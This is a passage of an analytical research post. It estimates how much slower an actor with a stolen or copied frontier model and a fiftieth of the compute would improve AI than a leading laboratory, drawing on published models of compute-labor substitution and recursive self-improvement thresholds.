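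Both models assume a laboratory with enough compute to repeat its own training run in 100 days. Suppose an actor has a copy of the laboratory's AI model, which took 10²⁹ FLOP to train, but only one fiftieth of the compute. Training another model of that size would take it 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. To match the laboratory's starting point of 100 days through efficiency alone, the actor would have to make the recipe 50 times as efficient, which is 5.6 doublings.

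The actor could instead keep training the old weights, as the laboratory does in Davidson's spreadsheet by putting half its compute into continuous retraining. That is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a day for the laboratory and 10²⁵ for the actor. If training efficiency doubles every d days, the effective compute added after t days is

(compute per day) × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

If efficiency doubles every month, as it does at the start of Davidson's model, this formula gives the laboratory a total of 1.65 × 10²⁹ FLOP after 60 days, close to his figure of 1.6 × 10²⁹.

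How fast the actor's efficiency improves depends on where its discoveries come from. If it can use everything the laboratory finds, the pace is the same. If it works alone, less compute means slower research, and there are several ways to estimate how much slower:

- The researchers behind the forecast AI 2027 interviewed AI researchers, who expected progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. Extended to a fiftieth, progress would be 2.4 times slower. The interviews assumed the same number of researchers, however, and the actor also has fewer chips to run its agents on.
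- In the later Forethought report's equation, research effort raises the pace of progress with an exponent of 0.6. A fiftieth of the compute for both agents and experiments makes progress 50^0.6, or about 10 times, slower.
- If progress is proportional to compute, it is 50 times slower.

| Case | Efficiency doubles every | Time to double the model's effective training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 1 month | 2.5 months |
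| Actor using all the laboratory's discoveries | 1 month | 8 months |
| Actor alone, by the interviews | 2.4 months | 16 months |
| Actor alone, by Forethought's exponent | 10 months | 4 years |
| Actor alone, progress proportional to compute | 50 months | 10 years |

These figures hold each pace constant, so they leave out the acceleration that Davidson is interested in. They also assume that training the old weights further works as well as a simple sum suggests. Even so, access to other people's discoveries appears to matter more to the actor than its own research. An actor that can copy a leader's methods is a few months slower, while one that has to find everything itself could be years slower.

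Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a general reason why the delay matters. His model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa ÷ σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches a successor model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Each small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and the gains die out if it is below 1. An actor that can't pretrain has a low χ for recipe discoveries, since they don't reach its next model. If a ÷ σ were 2, for example, its loop would amplify gains only if more than half of the potential benefit reached that model.

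Even when R is above 1, gains can't grow faster than ln R ÷ τ, however much research the actor does, where τ is the time it takes for a discovery to produce a better research model. If R is 2, a laboratory with a six-month cycle can amplify a gain fourfold in a year, while an actor that waits 3.6 years for each new model can amplify it by about 21% a year.

Burtsev also shows that a group of actors can be above the threshold even when none of them is above it alone, because a discovery in one place raises productivity in another. This favors an actor that follows published research and uses new open models. His paper is theoretical, and he describes its numerical scenarios as demonstrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

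### Can research labor replace compute?

The interviews and Forethought's exponent differ because nobody knows how well careful thinking can replace experiments. If thousands of agents can find good designs through reasoning and a few small tests, an actor with a strong model and few chips could discover nearly as much as a laboratory. But extra agents would add almost nothing if every idea needs a large test.

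Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, which is how readily companies replace one with the other when relative prices change. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits output. At 0, adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

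Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade, so a company that could easily substitute compute for labor should have moved strongly toward compute. Whitfill and Wu regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices. The slope, which is the elasticity of substitution, was 2.58, so compute and labor looked like strong substitutes.

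A second version of the estimate assumes that research requires experiments close in size to the best current models. It measures compute by the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. As models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so this version implies that compute and labor are almost perfect complements.

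An actor with as many capable researchers as a leading laboratory but a fiftieth of the research compute would have 37% of the laboratory's effective research effort if the elasticity is 2.58 and compute and labor have equal weight in the equation. If compute and labor are perfect complements, it would have 2%. The interviewed researchers expected to keep 60% of their pace with a tenth of the compute, which fits an elasticity of 2.58 much better than it fits perfect complements.

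The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and many of the wages are estimates from sources such as job postings. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which may be why it fits so closely. They warn that this regression could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. A later Epoch AI estimate puts OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 at about a tenth of its research compute, which is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like laboratories to give teams random amounts of labor and compute, or at least to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers,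 twice the compute or both.

An actor without a large cluster could still make progress at its own scale if the experiments it needs shrink in proportion to the models it trains. An actor that trains models a fiftieth the size of a large laboratory's would need experiments a fiftieth the size, so it could run as many as the laboratory can. It would be at a disadvantage only when developing recipes for runs too large for it to carry out anyway. Some of what it finds, however, might not work in larger runs.

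Using agents doesn't get around a shortage of chips either, because agents need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory with 1.7 million H100s can expand its use of agents like this and still run experiments, but a small actor has to choose between agents and experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues combine these uncertainties into a single test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It multiplies three quantities:

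(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (rise in capability per unit of training efficiency) > 1

The first factor is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The product exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI, and the index rose 16 points from early 2025 to Opus 4.8, which comes to about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true increase is probably even further below 15%.

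Only the third quantity changes for an actor without a cluster, because gains in training efficiency don't raise a model's capability until someone trains a model with them. If retrofits and distillation delivered half of the usual effect, this quantity would fall from 6.5 to 3.25 and the threshold would rise from 15% to 31%. That is more than three times today's 9%, whereas a laboratory's threshold of 15% is less than twice today's figure. In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.
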